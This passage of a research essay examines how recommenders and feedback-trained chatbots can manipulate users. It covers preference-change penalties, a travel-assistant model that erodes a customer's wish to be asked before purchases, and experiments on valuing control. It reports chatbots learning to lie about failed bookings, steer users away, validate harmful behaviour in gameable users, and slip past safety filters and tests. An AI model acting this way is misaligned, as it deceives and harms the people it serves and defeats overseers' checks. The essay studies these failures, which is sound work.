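Here r(u) is the engagement according to preferences u. The three sets of preferences are the user's actual ones at step t, her initial ones, and those she would have had at step t with a random feed. The weights w₁ and w₂ set the penalty's strength, and both were 1 in the experiments. The next table gives the results when training and evaluation used the simulated users' true preferences. The short-sighted systems considered only the current step, while the others used reinforcement learning (RL) over a long horizon.

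| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted, no penalty | RL, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalty | RL, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| With a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, reinforcement learning achieved the highest engagement by concentrating users in one region of the circle, but the content it showed them had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-sighted system pushed users the same way, but less strongly. With the penalty, reinforcement learning kept users much closer to both reference points, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that depends on engagement would notice it.

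They treat the sum as a better approximation of real value than any single row. But the penalised systems were trained to maximise this sum, so their higher totals show only that training worked. Whether the users were better off depends on whether the two reference points are good ones.

A company would have to rely on the learned model instead of true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders entirely on simulated choices from that model. The penalty still worked, raising the true sum from 3.36 to 15.52. The model estimated these sums at 7.17 and 15.15, so it ranked the two recommenders correctly but put the manipulative one's sum at more than twice its true value. This may be because the manipulative recommender led users to preferences that were rare in the training records, which came from largely random feeds. A company could use such estimates to choose between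 two assistants, but they might greatly underestimate how much control value one of them will destroy.

### The penalty on ten trips

The penalised objective also applies to the travel customer, who starts with k = 3, faces an asking cost of 5 and would have kept her control value without the assistant. Always bypassing her scores 34 by her actual preferences and 10 by each of the other two sets of preferences, while always asking scores 20 by all three. With equal weights, asking has the higher total, 60 to 54. If the two added terms get half weight, bypassing has the higher total, 44 to 40.

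| Weight on each added term | Always bypassing | Always asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 44 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 48 | 48 |
| 1 | 54 | 60 |

The weights have this effect because the formula is a rescaled penalty on the gap between two scores. For an assistant that always bypasses her, the scores are 34 and 10, and the gap of 24 equals what the assistant gains through the fall in k. Equal weights amount to subtracting a third of that gap for each of the two reference points, or 16 in total, which is enough to cancel bypassing's lead of 14. Half weights subtract a quarter for each, or 12 in total, which is too little.

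The required weight rises with the number of trips. Bypassing catches up with asking after six trips at a weight of 0.5, and after thirty at a weight of 0.9. Asking stays ahead for any number of trips only if the weight is at least 1. This is because once k has reached 0, each further bypass gains 2 by her actual preferences and loses 1 by each reference point, so the gains and losses cancel at equal weights. A developer who tuned the weights in a short trial could find that the assistant asks reliably during the trial, even though it would do better over a year by bypassing customers.

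Equal weights also leave little margin for a higher asking cost. If it rises from 5 to 5.5, asking earns 45 over ten trips and bypassing still earns 54. The path-specific objective, which ignores the gain from a lower k, protects her up to an asking cost of 6. The penalised objective counts that gain in full and then subtracts a penalty meant to outweigh it.

The penalty can also miss the change in her preferences while it is happening. Suppose the assistant keeps asking but says its approval screen is for nervous beginners, and k falls to 0. Each question still scores 2 under all three sets of preferences, because k affects the score only if the assistant bypasses her. The measured gap therefore stays at zero until the assistant starts buying tickets without asking, by which time she no longer minds.

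### A random assistant is a poor baseline

These calculations assume that the customer's natural k is 3. A literal copy of Carroll and colleagues' method would estimate k with a random assistant that flips a coin on each trip to decide whether to ask. But this assistant also lowers her k, because it bypasses her about half the time. By the tenth trip, her k would average about 0.1. Judged by the preferences she would have had with the coin-flipping assistant, ten bypasses are worth about 28 instead of 10. With equal weights, always bypassing her then scores about 72, and always asking scores about 60.

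A random feed makes some sense as a baseline for a recommender because it removes the recommender's power to choose what people see. But an assistant that decides at random whether to ask a customer doesn't restore her say in the decision. Carroll and colleagues' ideal is a person with full control over how her tastes develop, which suggests a baseline that gives the customer more choice, such as an assistant that always asks or one that lets her decide for each kind of trip whether to be asked. Kanwal and Tran note that the right baseline also depends on culture and on a person's stage of development. For example, a teenager using an assistant for the first time might need a different baseline from a frequent flyer who has used many.

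### How far simulated users resemble real ones

In each of these experiments, the researchers designed a setup that rewarded influence. Krueger and colleagues write that drift occurs by construction in their news site, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. This is reasonable for testing a remedy, but it can't show how often the incentive arises outside such experiments.

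The rules for how preferences change also concern content. On the news site, people grow fonder of whatever they see. If control value followed that rule, each question would make a customer more attached to being asked, and each bypass would make her less attached. The worked model includes only the second effect. She might also react in a way no exposure rule covers, such as cancelling her subscription the first time her assistant spends money without permission.

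Some newer simulations drop the hand-written rules. *SimUSER* (2025) uses language models to simulate the users of a film site. When the site recommended only action and horror films, fifty simulated users came to rate those genres higher, especially after more than twenty pages. This matches a known effect of repeated exposure on people, but the models may have reproduced it because their training data described such behaviour.

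*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a user who can resist a recommender by using the platform less. Her opinion starts at x₀, and she keeps seeing posts with opinion u₀. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at ηx₀ + (1 − η)u₀, where η is the weight on her original opinion. If she gradually uses the platform less, her opinion returns to x₀. A travel customer could likewise book more trips herself after a few unwanted purchases. An assistant scored on the total satisfaction from the trips it books would then gain less from wearing her down, because it would book fewer of her later trips.

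### Evidence from people's own feeds

Field experiments with real users have tested how feeds affect people, though not the penalty. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension reordered, replaced or added posts according to one of five algorithms meant to do social good, mostly by reducing hostility between parties. On average, the algorithms narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The effect on the main index was small, at about 0.03 standard deviations. The experiment changed feeds only on desktop computers, so a platform that changed everyone's feed might have a larger effect.

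The simulated users became more partisan after seeing opposing posts, but in another result, adding news from ideologically diverse sources reduced hostility towards a party by 0.044 standard deviations. That result concerns hostility rather than a tendency to click on one's own side's posts, and a balanced selection of news rather than a run of posts from the other side. Still, it casts doubt on whether a strategy of provoking users would work as reliably on people as it did in the simulation.

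The algorithms reduced the time people spent on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased it on X by 0.32 minutes. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing algorithm isn't necessarily the one that keeps people there longest. If so, a company may gain more by choosing posts that better fit its users' existing tastes than by changing those tastes.

A feed's influence can persist after people stop using it. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. People who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on policy and current events, by about 0.12 standard deviations. People who switched from the algorithmic to the chronological feed didn't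 shift back. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party allegiance or on hostility between parties.

Part of the explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after turning it off. An assistant's effects could persist in a similar way. A customer who switches on automatic approval during a busy month may leave it on for years, and she would have less say even if she cared about it as much as before. Restoring her old assistant wouldn't bring back the requests for her approval unless it also reset the setting.

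Higher engagement doesn't show that a system has changed anyone's preferences, either. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses a live video recommender in which one correction to the training method raised watch time by 0.85 percent. The system's design assumes that recommendations change users over time, but its developers didn't isolate that effect, so the gain may have come from a better selection of videos. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a content moderation campaign made the platform more engaging even after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender learned from what people did during the campaign, and not only that the campaign persuaded them. A travel assistant's ratings could likewise rise because it had learned which airlines a customer likes.

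Separating these explanations requires a measurement that doesn't depend on what the assistant has learned. When nobody can observe preferences directly, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing how people act when they face the same decision. A company could randomly give customers an assistant that always asks them or one that often bypasses them, then after six months give everyone the same test booking to review or let through. If the customers who had been bypassed reviewed it less often, the cause could still be trust or habit rather than a lower control value. Using an unfamiliar assistant with a stated error rate for the test booking would largely remove differences in trust, but not in habit.

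## Chatbots trained on feedback from simulated users

A recommender can influence people only through what it shows them, but a chatbot can also flatter and lie to them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users and found that the chatbots learned to do both. One of the tasks, booking flights, hotels and tickets, closely resembles the travel example.

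### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot with safety training. Each round of further training had four steps.

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, starting from situations that another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote in advance.
2. A language model playing the user rates each reply from 1 to 10 from that user's point of view.
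3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down.
4. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely.

They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising. KTO needs only individual examples labeled good or bad, not comparisons between two answers to the same question, so it suits the feedback that companies collect for free. Like other training on ratings of finished replies, KTO resembles scoring by final preferences.

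About 128,000 opening prompts covered four kinds of use, divided into 28 sub-environments such as gambling or hotel reservations. In the first experiments, all users were *gameable*, meaning a chatbot could get good ratings from them by harmful means.

| Use | Opening prompts | Chatbot's turns | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | 76,800 | 1 | gives appropriate advice | encourages drug use, theft or violence if the user is tempted |
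| Booking | 12,800 | 2 | admits that the booking failed | claims success, avoids the subject or talks the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky action | 25,600 | 2 | mostly appropriate, with some lapses | leaves out the dangers, so that far more users go ahead |
| Political questions | 12,800 | 1 | often agrees with the user | agrees with even the most extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Training models to imitate only the best-rated conversations gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably.

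Copying only the best-rated trips could be a problem for the travel customer even if her control value stays the same. Suppose she rates each trip afterwards, k = 3, and being asked takes 5 off a ticket's value to her. A good ticket is then worth 7 to her if the assistant bought it without asking and 5 if she approved it. A bad ticket bought without asking is worth −13. If the assistant asks on about half of the trips, unapproved tickets make up both the best-rated and the worst-rated sixteenth. An assistant that copied only the best-rated trips would learn to buy without asking, although asking scores higher on average. KTO also learns from the worst-rated trips, which works against this.

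### Dependence as a cue

Few real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues divided the therapy users into two groups. They had Claude write character traits for each group, implying that gameable users were "gullible/overdependent on the chatbot therapist" and easy to convince, and that the others were independent and could make their own decisions. The chatbot saw these traits in notes labelled as its memory of the user. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll explained that the gameable users gave approving ratings to replies that validated harmful behaviour, while the others preferred compassionate replies that set boundaries.

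Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to treat them harmfully while behaving appropriately with nearly everyone else. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs* reports that the amount of harm to gameable users hardly depended on how common they were. It suggests that learning depends on the absolute number of examples, since a language model can learn to talk about Paris even if less than 5 percent of its training text is about the city.

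One pair of prompts, about a restaurant owner named Mateo who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife, differed only in how the notes described him. When they described him as receptive to feedback about his anger, the chatbot praised him for acknowledging the harm and offered to explore its causes. When they described him as believing the chatbot's advice was infallible, it told him his staff and family were to blame and that he should assert his dominance.

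A follow-up experiment suggests that the chatbot had learned to treat dependence as a sign of what feedback a user would give, rather than to prey on dependent people in particular. The researchers replaced the traits about dependence with hints about favourite colours, and made the users who liked red gameable and those who liked blue not. The chatbot learned to target the users who liked red, and it did so faster than it had learned to target the "gullible" ones. Williams and colleagues suspect that describing a user as gullible makes a chatbot more careful at first. They also point out that the "gullible" users weren't gullible when they gave ratings, because they consistently rewarded only support for what they were already inclined to do.

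The chatbot could also identify gameable users without a label. In one version, both groups started with identical messages, and the chatbot had to tell them apart by their responses. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with other users, some of whom received harmful advice because the chatbot mistook them for gameable users.

A travel assistant could similarly learn from incidental details which customers mind when it acts without asking them. Asking only those customers would be good service, but the same ability could let an assistant wear down only the customers whose control value falls easily. If they make up 2 percent of customers and their k falls from 3 to 0, the average k falls by 0.06, so a limit on the average change would probably not prevent this.

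Outside raters are harder to target because a chatbot usually has no information about the particular person who will judge its answer. But Carroll concludes that any memory of specific users lets a model exploit their individual weaknesses.

### Steering users away from a booking

In the booking task, the chatbot's attempt to book always fails, and only the chatbot sees the error message. Users tend to give poor ratings to replies that mention the error. The chatbot therefore learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had never tried, or to suggest that the user might not want to book after all.

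One user wanted a weekend pass for a film festival but worried that the subtitles would be tiring. The original chatbot mentioned a technical problem and said it would try again. After training on user feedback, it invented dates and a price of $50. A version trained with a second model filtering out harmful conversations agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested that the user try a shorter film or a trailer before committing to a pass.

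This last reply formally leaves the decision with the user, but the chatbot doesn't tell them that it couldn't get the ticket. The reply also resembles the behavior Russell worries about, in which a system makes people's preferences easier to satisfy, because a user who no longer wants the ticket has no reason to complain about not getting it. However, the preference at stake is for a ticket, not for a say in the decision. The ratings also show only that replies of this kind pleased the simulated user, which doesn't establish that the user stopped wanting to go.

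The setup may also have encouraged the steering. Some error messages included an instruction not to suggest buying tickets, and talking the user out of the purchase is one way to follow it. That instruction can't explain the lies, which appeared even when the error message included an instruction not to give false information.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. These came from two public collections of human judgements about harmful and harmless answers. The examples made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75 percent of the training data.

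They then had GPT-4o-mini judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions:

- a general question about whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful;
- the same question with a written list of principles;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with anything above 2 removed;
- the general question again, but with the harmful conversations used as examples of what not to do.

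The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best, and using the harm score and the negative examples together didn't combine their benefits. In the booking task, filtering could stop the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but it then learned to steer users away from booking. Users would eventually discover a missing reservation but might never notice that the chatbot had talked them out of making one. Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains and each detector pushes the behaviour into a subtler form.

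The filters failed for two reasons. In the booking and risky-action tasks, they failed because the judge passed many manipulative conversations, even though it was shown the failed bookings and the researchers had instructed it to count hiding errors from the user as deception.

In the therapy and political tasks, the judge did remove most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful. It had trained only on borderline cases, where users apparently rated slightly worse replies above slightly better ones. The summary suggests that the chatbot extrapolated from this pattern and gave replies much worse than any in its training. If so, removing every harmful example isn't enough, because training on the ratings of the rest can still make a chatbot harmful.

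Both problems would be worse for a filter meant to protect control value. An extra confirmation request, or a remark that the approval screen is for nervous beginners, may not look harmful to a judge on its own. The damage may show only across many trips, so a judge that reads one conversation at a time would have little to detect. The assistant could also extrapolate if customers consistently gave slightly higher ratings to slightly less consultation.

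### Why standard tests missed the behaviour

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures how much a chatbot's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests or rejects an answer. The second measures how much more positive its feedback on a piece of work becomes when, for example, the user claims to like it. Higher scores are worse in all three columns.

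| Chatbot | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy, 2 percent gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy, with safety data added | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Political questions | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Risky action | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

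The chatbot that harmed only the 2 percent of users who were gameable looked slightly better than the original. The chatbot trained with safety data had the best scores for sycophancy in answers and for toxicity, and the second-best for sycophancy in feedback, but it was still harmful in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on these tests might well have chosen it as the safest.

The tests missed the behaviour partly because their questions contain no sign that a gameable user is asking. In the comments below the summary, the researchers guess that adding the character traits to the questions would reveal much more. The chatbots carried their habits over to sub-environments they hadn't trained on, and the one trained on risky actions consistently lied about bookings, so the unfamiliarity of the tests doesn't fully explain why they missed the behaviour. A developer can look for harm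 by having a judge read conversations with the kinds of user the chatbot trained on, but outside testers usually can't, and the judge may miss subtle steering.

A single conversation also doesn't show whether customers are coming to value their own control less. A tester would have to follow the same customers over time and report results for small groups as well as averages.

### Exploiting dependence is not creating it

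The therapy chatbot exploited dependence that the researchers had written into the users' traits. The researchers did not measure whether it made users more dependent, and the design gave it no chance to, because the chatbot replied only once in each conversation and the users' traits were fixed in advance. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour *feedback gaming* rather than "feedback tampering", an older term they think fits deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in preferences or values.

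The incentive in the risky-action task is closer to the one in the travel model. The chatbot's first reply affects whether the user takes a risk such as skipping medication, and users who take the risk have a good experience and tend to give higher ratings afterwards. The chatbot can therefore get higher ratings by first changing the user's situation. But the researchers built the good experience into the simulation, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to lead so consistently to higher ratings.

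The experiments also included conversations of up to ten turns, which would have given a slower strategy time to work. Training was so unstable that harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly compared with one or two turns. This is weak evidence against slow manipulation, since the training method may not have been good enough to find it. In the worked model, bypassing the customer becomes the better strategy only on the fourth trip, so a two-turn experiment would be too short to reveal that incentive even if the users had a control value.

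Taken literally, one chatbot's reasoning described an intention to keep a user dependent. The researchers asked it to reason in a hidden scratchpad before replying to Pedro, who was addicted to methamphetamine and relied heavily on its guidance. It wrote that it needed to validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". But training had scored only a single reply, so a return visit would not have increased the chatbot's reward, and the instructions had pressed it to keep looking for deeper motives. Williams and colleagues also warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer. More often, their chatbots argued that the harmful advice was good for the user.

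### Later studies

Research since 2024 supports parts of the result, but none of the studies described here repeats the experiment with a newer model and users whose preferences change. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) describes misalignment that emerges when language models compete for audiences. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a mild example from real users, in which a chatbot trained on their heart reactions learned to overuse "bye, sending love!"

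Training over longer conversations now works better than it did for Williams and colleagues. *UserRL* (2025) trained models on many-turn tasks with simulated users, and in some evaluations the gains carried over to real people. Scoring the whole conversation worked better than drawing fine distinctions between individual turns. This helps teach an assistant to be useful, but it also lets training reward an early message for its effect on later ones. To train empathetic chatbots, *RLVER* (2025) used changes in a simulated user's emotions as the reward, and the results depended heavily on how the simulated users behaved. This reward gives a chatbot a direct incentive to change how users feel, though a passing emotion is not a lasting change in what they want.

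Evidence on newer models comes mainly from instructing them to manipulate, not from training them on feedback. *CogManip* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 goals such as steering the user to a particular option, prolonging the conversation or increasing the user's dependence. The model's score rose by 0.70 for tactics that foster dependence and by 0.36 for emotional blackmail. This shows that the model can use such tactics when they serve its goal, but not that training on approval would give it such a goal.

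Tests have also become more specific. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) looks for manipulation directly, unlike the sycophancy tests. It measures what a model does and how participants' beliefs and behaviour change, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) focuses on detecting manipulation that targets vulnerable users.

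Two recent simulations include users whose dependence on the chatbot changes. In *CoMPASS* (2026), a simulated user begins by deferring to the chatbot on minor matters, asking what to do rather than what the options are, and later struggles to decide anything without it. This resembles a gradual loss of interest in making one's own decisions, but the change is scripted, and the test measures whether the chatbot reinforces it.

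*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) lets the chatbot affect the outcome. Simulated students who consulted a chatbot with an affirming style ended with an average AI dependence of 0.446 and self-reliance of 0.452, compared with 0.115 and 0.781 in a class without AI. In this version, students' dependence didn't affect how often they used the chatbot. Most of the change came directly from an evaluator that updated the students' scores after each exchange, so the result depends on that evaluator's judgement. The researchers chose the affirming style themselves, so the simulation can't show whether training would favour it.

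Williams and colleagues treated gameability as a fixed trait, which may be too simple. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that susceptibility varied with how a model framed its message, that some effects lasted at least a week, and that repeated exposure was associated with lower rates of recovery. If susceptibility can build up, an assistant could increase the number of users it can exploit. But susceptibility to pressure differs from control value, since a person may give in to an urgent message and resent it afterwards.

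To test the incentive itself, researchers could give simulated customers a control value, k, that changes with how the assistant treats them, bring the same customers back for many trips, and train the assistant on the sum of their ratings. They could then compare the change in k with the change under an assistant that always asks. This would show whether ordinary training teaches the assistant to lower k to get higher total ratings. The researchers would still have to invent the rule for how k falls, unless they took it from experiments with people.

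## Experiments on how much people value control

To simulate the travel customer realistically, researchers would need to know how much people value control and how that changes when an assistant stops asking them. Laboratory experiments provide good evidence on how much people value control, but very little on how that changes.

The value people place on control is hard to measure because they keep decisions for many reasons. A customer who insists on choosing her own flight may think she will choose better, distrust the assistant or dislike taking risks. Bartling and colleagues designed a two-part experiment that removes these reasons and measures how much people value control itself.

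### Putting a price on control

In the first part, two people share a project. The *principal* starts with the right to run it and can hand that right to the *agent*. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions, and in most of the games, one version pays the principal more and the other pays the agent more. That person also picks an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of success, and alone pays for the effort. Without knowing what effort the agent has chosen, the principal states the lowest effort at which she would hand over the project. The agent gets it only if his choice is at least that high. Her best answer is the level at which she is indifferent between keeping the project and handing it over, whatever effort she expects from him.

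In one of the ten games, a successful project pays the principal 220 points if she runs it and 190 if the agent does, while a failed one pays 100. An effort of 60 gives her a 60% chance of success and costs her 36 points, so running the project herself is worth 0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136 points on average. If the agent runs it with an effort of 40, she gets 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100, which is also 136. A principal who cares only about her average earnings would therefore demand an effort of at least 40 before handing over the project. One who demands at least 60 hands it over only if doing so is worth at least 154 points, so she is willing to give up as much as 18 points to stay in charge.

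Average earnings can mislead, since she may also dislike risk or care what the agent earns. The second part deals with this by turning her choices into pairs of gambles. One gamble has the payoffs she would face if she kept the project, and the other has those she would face if the agent ran it with exactly the effort she demanded. For each gamble, she names the smallest certain sum she would accept instead. The instructions don't mention control or explain that the gambles come from her own earlier choices. Because she was indifferent between the two options in the first part,

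price of the control gamble + value of control = price of the delegation gamble.

The 69 principals in Zurich priced the delegation gambles 16.7 percent higher on average than the control gambles, which means they had required better terms to give up control. Of these principals, 83 percent placed a positive value on control and 16 percent a negative value. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights: A Note on Team vs Individual Decision-Making*, repeated the experiment in Cologne and found a difference of 17.0 percent.

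Bartling and colleagues also checked several other explanations. Principals who were more averse to losses didn't value control more, so a general reluctance to part with things doesn't explain the result. A belief that personal involvement brings luck doesn't explain it either, since 91 percent of principals would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their own payments. Confusion is also an unlikely explanation, because principals saw both gambles side by side and could revise their choices.

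The method has another advantage for studying assistants. A principal has to choose a version and an effort level whether or not she runs the project, so keeping control takes no extra thought. The price therefore excludes the asking cost, q, as well as the information value of asking, v.

It still differs somewhat from the travel customer's k. She may mind being bypassed by her assistant more than a principal minds handing over the project, because the principal has agreed to it. But running a project involves more than approving or blocking someone else's plan, so an approval screen might give her only part of what the principals were paying for.

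### Large and small decisions

When Bartling and colleagues doubled all the payoffs, the value participants placed on control roughly doubled. This suggests that the value grows with the stakes, rather than being a small fixed sum that would become negligible in important decisions. But even the higher stakes were modest. Participants earned about 75 Swiss francs for a session of two to three hours.

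If control value grows with the stakes outside the laboratory, the incentive to reduce it should be strongest for small, frequent decisions. Doubling the stakes of a trip doubles v but doesn't make the approval screen take longer to read. In the worked model, v would rise from 3 to 6 while q stayed at 5, so the assistant would ask for approval even if the customer placed no value on control. A customer who has stopped caring about control over small bookings might also stop caring about control over large ones, but none of these experiments tested for that.

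Principals also valued control itself more when the agent's interests matched their own. Control is more useful when interests conflict, but the method removes this instrumental value. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may enjoy a decision more when it also benefits somebody else. If so, the finding may not apply to software that has no earnings. If it does apply, people could keep valuing control even over an assistant whose goals exactly match theirs.

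### What people are paying for

A simpler experiment also found that people give up money for control. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, let participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also asked participants how likely each answer was to be right. Based on those estimates, participants would have maximised their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. The average participant was willing to sacrifice 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings.

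Participants were also overconfident. According to an earlier version of *The Control Premium*, they chose to rely on themselves 20 percent more often than they would have if they had held accurate beliefs and maximised their earnings, and overconfidence explained some of the difference. Overconfidence is probably also part of the reason some customers insist on checking every booking. An assistant with a good record could correct their overconfidence, and they would then check less without caring less about control.

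Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, used the two-part method in France and Japan to find out why people value control. They considered three motives: not wanting to be subject to another person's decisions (independence), wanting to decide for others (power) and wanting to carry out one's own decisions (self-reliance). To separate them, they varied who or what would take over the project. Some principals faced a human agent. Others faced a simple computer program with no other person involved, so only self-reliance could matter. A third group faced the same program, but a human who made no decisions received the agent's payoff, so power could matter as well as self-reliance, but not independence.

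| Who would take over | Value of control in France (points) | Value of control in Japan (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A human | 41 | 19 |
| A program | 37 | 41 |
| A program acting for a human | 42 | 31 |

In both countries, self-reliance was the only motive with a significant positive effect, although Ferreira and colleagues had expected all three motives to matter. They note that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different design, did find a desire for independence. Across all groups, 89 percent of principals put a positive value on control.

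If self-reliance is the main motive, people will still value control when the other party is a machine. That motive would also cast some doubt on approval screens, because a customer who wants to carry out her own decisions may get little satisfaction from agreeing to a flight her assistant picked, and might prefer to choose from a list.

These results don't settle whether control value is a bonus from being in charge, a loss from having somebody else in charge, or both, because the two-part method measures only the total. The answer determines whether an assistant gains by raising control value or by lowering it. Bartling and colleagues say that future research could separate the bonus from the loss. Experiments could include cases in which people lose the right to decide but nobody else gains it, as when an owner sells a company and leaves.

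### When the delegate is a machine

The program used in France and Japan was much simpler than an AI assistant. It always picked the version that paid the agent's side more, and it set its effort at random. Even so, Japanese principals valued control more than twice as much when facing the program as when facing a human, while French principals valued it about equally in both cases. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the Japanese principals may have disliked one human having power over another, so that control appealed to them more when no human was on the other side.

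In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) asked each participant how willing they were to delegate hiring decisions and forecasts to an AI and to a human. Participants delegated too little to both, even after learning that both outperformed them, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf conclude that reluctance to use algorithms may come less from distrust of AI than from a general wish to decide for oneself.

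That conclusion fits the other experiments, but willingness to delegate is a cruder measure than the two-part price. Participants may not have fully believed the performance figures, or may have thought their own case was different. They may also have preferred the AI because they trusted it more, rather than because they cared less about keeping control from a machine. Researchers could test these explanations by repeating the French and Japanese experiment with a capable AI instead of the random program.

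People's willingness to hand over decisions may also depend on how the assistant chooses. *trust in interactions with ai systems*, from the Swiss economics institute TWI, describes an experiment in which people could let an algorithm choose between lotteries for them. Most were happy from the start to use one that picked the lottery with the highest average payoff. Noticeably fewer used one that tried to predict their choice from their earlier ones. A travel assistant that learns its customer's tastes resembles the less popular algorithm, so people might be slower to hand decisions to it than most research on algorithms suggests.

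Over repeated rounds of the experiment, people mostly stuck with their first choice about whether to delegate. This is some evidence against rapid change in how much people value control. But the experiment didn't put a monetary value on control, and someone can keep delegating while caring less and less about having done so.

### A stable trait or a response to circumstances

If the value someone places on control is a fixed part of their character, an assistant can't reduce it. Bartling and colleagues checked whether principals who valued control highly in some games also did so in others. Their measure, Cronbach's alpha, is 0 if the games have nothing in common and 1 if they all measure the same thing perfectly. It was 0.62, and it ranged from 0.47 to 0.75 in the French and Japanese groups. The differences between people were therefore moderately consistent across games.

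But each person played all ten games in one sitting, so these figures measure consistency only within that sitting. Someone who had come to value control less over the previous year could still answer consistently on the day of the test.

Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, surveyed large samples of the general population in nine countries. They found that a preference for making one's own choices was widespread but differed starkly between countries. The differences seemed to be related to power distance, which is how far people accept inequalities of power, but not to individualism. The evidence for this is weak because the study covers only nine countries. If upbringing and institutions do shape how much people value control, it can change over a generation, but an assistant would need it to change much faster.

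The Cologne experiment is weak evidence that how much people value control might also change more quickly. Besides testing individuals, Buffat and colleagues had 30 pairs of people act jointly as the principal, talking by online chat until they agreed. On average, the pairs valued control about as much as individuals did. But in nine pairs, at least one member said afterwards that they had felt excluded or had given up at some point. Those pairs valued control at 38.7 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for the other 21.

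The result from Buffat and colleagues is worth following up, but it doesn't show that exclusion raised anybody's control value, because they didn't assign people to good and bad partnerships. Feeling ignored may make people want control more, or people who care a lot about control may argue more and feel excluded more easily. If the first explanation is right and also holds for assistants, a customer might become more insistent each time her assistant bypassed her. However, the members of a pair were competing with each other for influence, which a customer and her assistant are not.

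A randomised experiment gives stronger evidence that circumstances affect how readily people give up decisions. In *When Decisions Require Consideration, People Give Up Control*, Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) gave participants a series of investment problems. For each one, participants could pay 25 cents to have their own choice carried out, or accept for free the choice of "Pat", another participant who had mostly made common choices. One group had already worked through the problems and got their earlier choice if they paid. They let Pat decide 31 percent of the time. Another group saw the problems for the first time and had to make a choice if they paid. They let Pat decide 55 percent of the time. A third group, who had worked through the problems before but had to choose again, let Pat decide 46 percent of the time.

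Dykstra and colleagues conclude that preferences for control are malleable. But in terms of the travel model, they changed the asking cost, not k. Although participants who had to think harder gave up more decisions, nothing suggests that they cared less about making them. An assistant could exploit this by making its questions long and tedious, without changing anyone's attitude. A developer could also use it to protect customers, for example by letting them repeat last month's choice with one tap.

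The experiment also suggests that an assistant relying on common assumptions about its customers would often bypass people who wanted a say. People expected women to be much more willing than men to let somebody else decide, and people without degrees to be much more willing than graduates, but neither expectation was correct. The only robust difference was by age, with younger people more willing.

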